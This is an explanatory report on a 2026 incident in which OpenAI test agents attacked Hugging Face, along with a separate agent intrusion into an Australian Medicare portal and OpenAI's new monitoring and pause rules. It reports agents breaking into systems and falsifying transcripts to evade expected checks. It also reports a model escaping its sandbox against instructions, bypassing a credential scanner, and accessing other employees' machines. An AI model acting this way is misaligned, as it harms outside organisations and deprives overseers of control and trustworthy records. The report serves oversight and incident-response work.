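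Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to notice the agents' attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company uses a language model to sort through its security data, and that a combination of signals exposed the attack. Hugging Face shut the agents out about two days after they first extracted data from one of its servers. By then, the agents had copied four private code repositories.

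The attack began on a Saturday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal pages a responder within minutes on any day. That suggests a weekend alert may have gone unread at first, though the company doesn't say so.

Hugging Face knew that AI agents had attacked it, but not whose they were. On 17 July, OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files that OpenAI's agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, and its investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's software server and the same outside storage account. By then, each company had held part of the evidence for about a week. The programmer Simon Willison, who built a timeline from a talk OpenAI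 gave in August, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI learned what had happened (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

### Why earlier alerts did not stop the agents

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from OpenAI's report that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

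The alert of 27 June is the most instructive because the detection worked, coming within about a day of the agents taking control of the server. Responders traced the activity to the ExploitGym test and recognised that agents were using the server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the test. Their decision is easier to understand given that an agent might well scan a network during a hacking test. But a more complete log would not have changed it, since the staff already had the important facts.

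On 5 July, responders found an administrator account that no person had created. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and reported the security flaw to the server's developer. These were sensible repairs, but they didn't address the agents' willingness to attack the server. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know of the message board or understand its significance at the time, although responders had identified it eight days earlier. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July (UTC).

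OpenAI doesn't report any alarm during the attack. It had a system that monitored models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had used it mainly for internal coding work, not research tests. The tests also ran without Guardian, Codex's model reviewer. OpenAI later ran Guardian on some sessions from the attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary and doesn't give the number of sessions or the rate of false alarms.

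Many of the agents, including those coordinating the attack, stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them, but couldn't determine which one. OpenAI says it discovered the attack a week later, so stopping the agents was presumably not a response to it.

The alert of 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests five and a half hours later, at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors, and created another administrator account.

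Shutting everything down took even longer. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported that all work involving the main model and closely related versions had stopped, but on 29 July they found another version still in use. Stopping agents therefore depends partly on having an accurate list of where they are running.

### What investigators could reconstruct

The attack left a large amount of evidence, in several separate records.

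| Record | Contents | Known gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' transcripts | Reasoning and tool calls of about 1,300 agent runs | No times for individual actions, and small parts missing from most transcripts |
| Copy of the main message board | More than 70,000 messages and files | Messages that agents exchanged elsewhere |
| Hugging Face's reconstruction | About 17,600 actions by the attackers | Any actions that Hugging Face couldn't recover |

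*More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's technical timeline, which describes how investigators reconstructed the agents' actions. They recovered logs from an outside sandbox that the agents had used and matched them with Hugging Face's own platform logs, which let them link the actions to particular shell commands. With a language model doing much of the reading, they finished in hours what they say would usually take days.

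To test how complete their evidence was, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They estimate that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. They also estimated when individual actions happened and checked their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls. This let them determine which agent had started the board, which agents had given assignments to which others, and how quickly others had joined the attack.

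The reconstruction is good, but nobody could repeat the effort for every test. Many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens each, and a person would need about 50 hours to read one million tokens, or about 750,000 words. The investigators therefore had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 worth of free credits. The model made mistakes, such as overlooking a large amount of data for one chart and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. It was also one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that it had lied to them, but they aren't confident they would have noticed.

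Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had made the transcript show a different command from the one that ran. All the cases they found were small experiments. OpenAI, however, says that none of the attempts to manipulate tool-call records that it observed affected the logs its monitors receive. Both statements can be true only if the monitors use a different log from the transcripts that the investigators read. A log made by the kernel and stored out of the agents' reach would help settle the question.

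The agents had already worked out the answers to their tests. They tampered with the transcripts because they believed the scoring system would check them for cheating, but OpenAI had no such check in place. An agent that expects its record to affect its score has a reason to falsify the record, so a company that starts reading transcripts should expect more tampering.

The two investigations also reached different conclusions about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says the agents were looking online for solutions to their tests. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal answers. The second explanation fits the evidence better, since the agents already had the answers.

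The outside investigation by Wijk and colleagues can't confirm OpenAI's account of the missed warnings. It covered 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all its evidence dates from 7 July or later. When OpenAI rebuilt the server on 6 July, the new copy started without the earlier messages. OpenAI says it preserved the old server's storage, and its timeline includes messages from May, but the investigators saw only one transcript from before the rebuild. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded the company's safeguards and response from the investigation. OpenAI is therefore the only source for why staff let the test continue on 27 June.

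### The Medicare statistics portal

On 18 June, nine days before the first alert about the network scan, another OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. For an internal test, OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine. It read non-public files and wrote files to an internal server, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

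TechRadar reports that OpenAI discovered the access to the Medicare portal on 11 August, 54 days after it happened. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it found the activity while reviewing old training and test records because of the Hugging Face attack. No alarm led to the discovery, so without that attack the records of the access might have gone unread for much longer.

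Almost two months later, the records were still good enough for OpenAI to identify the affected web page and one of the reports involved. The government's own systems seem not to have detected the access in the meantime. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted the official investigation to examine why.

OpenAI then waited another 30 days before telling the government. On 10 September it emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. The total delay was 84 days. OpenAI says it had meant to give the agencies a detailed account once it finished its investigation, and accepts that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. A short early warning would have been more useful, because the agency could have started searching its own logs. Companies and governments often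 keep logs for only a few months, so after a delay this long, the evidence an affected organisation needs may already have been deleted.

The email didn't get a quick response either. Services Australia checked the inbox once a day and read the message on 11 September. It notified the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cybersecurity agency, on 15 September, and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. Official emails and text messages covered in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also show delays in Canberra.

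Hugging Face noticed its intruders within about two days, while the Australian government apparently learned of its intruder only from OpenAI. Hundreds of agents working for days at Hugging Face produced far more signals than one agent looking up statistics, so the difference doesn't prove that Hugging Face had better monitoring. It does suggest that a small, brief intrusion can easily go unnoticed unless the agent's operator checks its work.

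### Monitoring a whole sequence of actions

OpenAI had already built a system to notice such behaviour sooner, but it didn't cover these tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company first gave a small number of employees access to a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. The model sometimes acted outside its limits, so OpenAI paused access and added "trajectory-level monitoring", where a trajectory is the full sequence of actions an agent takes towards a goal.

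In one session, OpenAI had the model work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The contest's instructions said to submit results on GitHub, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour looking for a way out of its sandbox, found one, and published the results. OpenAI noticed soon afterwards and quickly withdrew the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

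An approval dialog would have been a poor defence during that hour because it covers one action at a time. A single failed attempt to leave a sandbox can look like an ordinary error, but a long series of them is much more revealing. In another session, a scanner blocked an action because it contained a login credential, and the model then reached the same result in a way the scanner didn't detect. OpenAI points out that each step in a sequence can look acceptable even when nobody would approve the outcome.

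The new monitor checks the sequence as it develops for signs that the model is getting around a user's instruction or a safety limit. If it finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and can let the work continue if the alarm was false. Guardian cannot stop an agent that escapes the sandbox on its own, because such an agent never requests permission to leave.

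To test the monitor, OpenAI recreated a small number of situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards in place. It says the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions and that those they missed were all of low severity. It doesn't say how many situations it tested, what share of the unwanted actions the safeguards caught or how often they raised false alarms. The model also didn't always repeat its original behaviour, which makes the comparison less exact.

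The judgement about severity is also open to question. One missed action was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill on that machine, and it did no harm only because it timed out before it ran. In another, without good reason, the model logged in to its user's other machines and tried to log in to some belonging to other employees. A monitor that misses such actions may also miss more harmful ones, such as the same command running successfully.

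On 20 July, OpenAI reported no serious violations in the several weeks since it had restored limited access to the model. It linked its agents to Hugging Face the same day. OpenAI was therefore already monitoring whole sequences of actions in one part of the company while hundreds of agents in another part carried out an attack without triggering a comparable alert.

### A deadline for stopping a run

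Since July, OpenAI has also monitored the reasoning and actions of its most advanced models during training and tests. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after the monitor flags something worrying. The most serious alerts page someone who can end the experiment, whatever the hour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work.

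Under this last rule, staff now need a reason to let a suspicious run continue. This addresses the failure on 27 June, when the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. If everyone meets the deadlines, OpenAI should pause a run about an hour after a serious flag, compared with the five and a half hours it took to begin stopping the tests on 19 July.

OpenAI says its current monitor would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly on the message board and in their reasoning. But OpenAI improved its monitoring with this attack in mind, and a system usually does better on a case its designers have already studied. Nobody outside the company has published a test of the claim.

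The number of alarms will also affect how well the rule works. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests. If a monitor wrongly flagged one run in a thousand, a batch of 20,000 would produce 20 false alarms, each of which could halt an experiment. Staff who receive many false alarms may start dismissing them, much as users do with approval dialogs. OpenAI says it deliberately made the first version of its sequence monitor cautious and has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions.

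The deadlines still depend on a person answering the page. In its August report, OpenAI said it was still developing a system that would end a test automatically if nobody responded within a short time.
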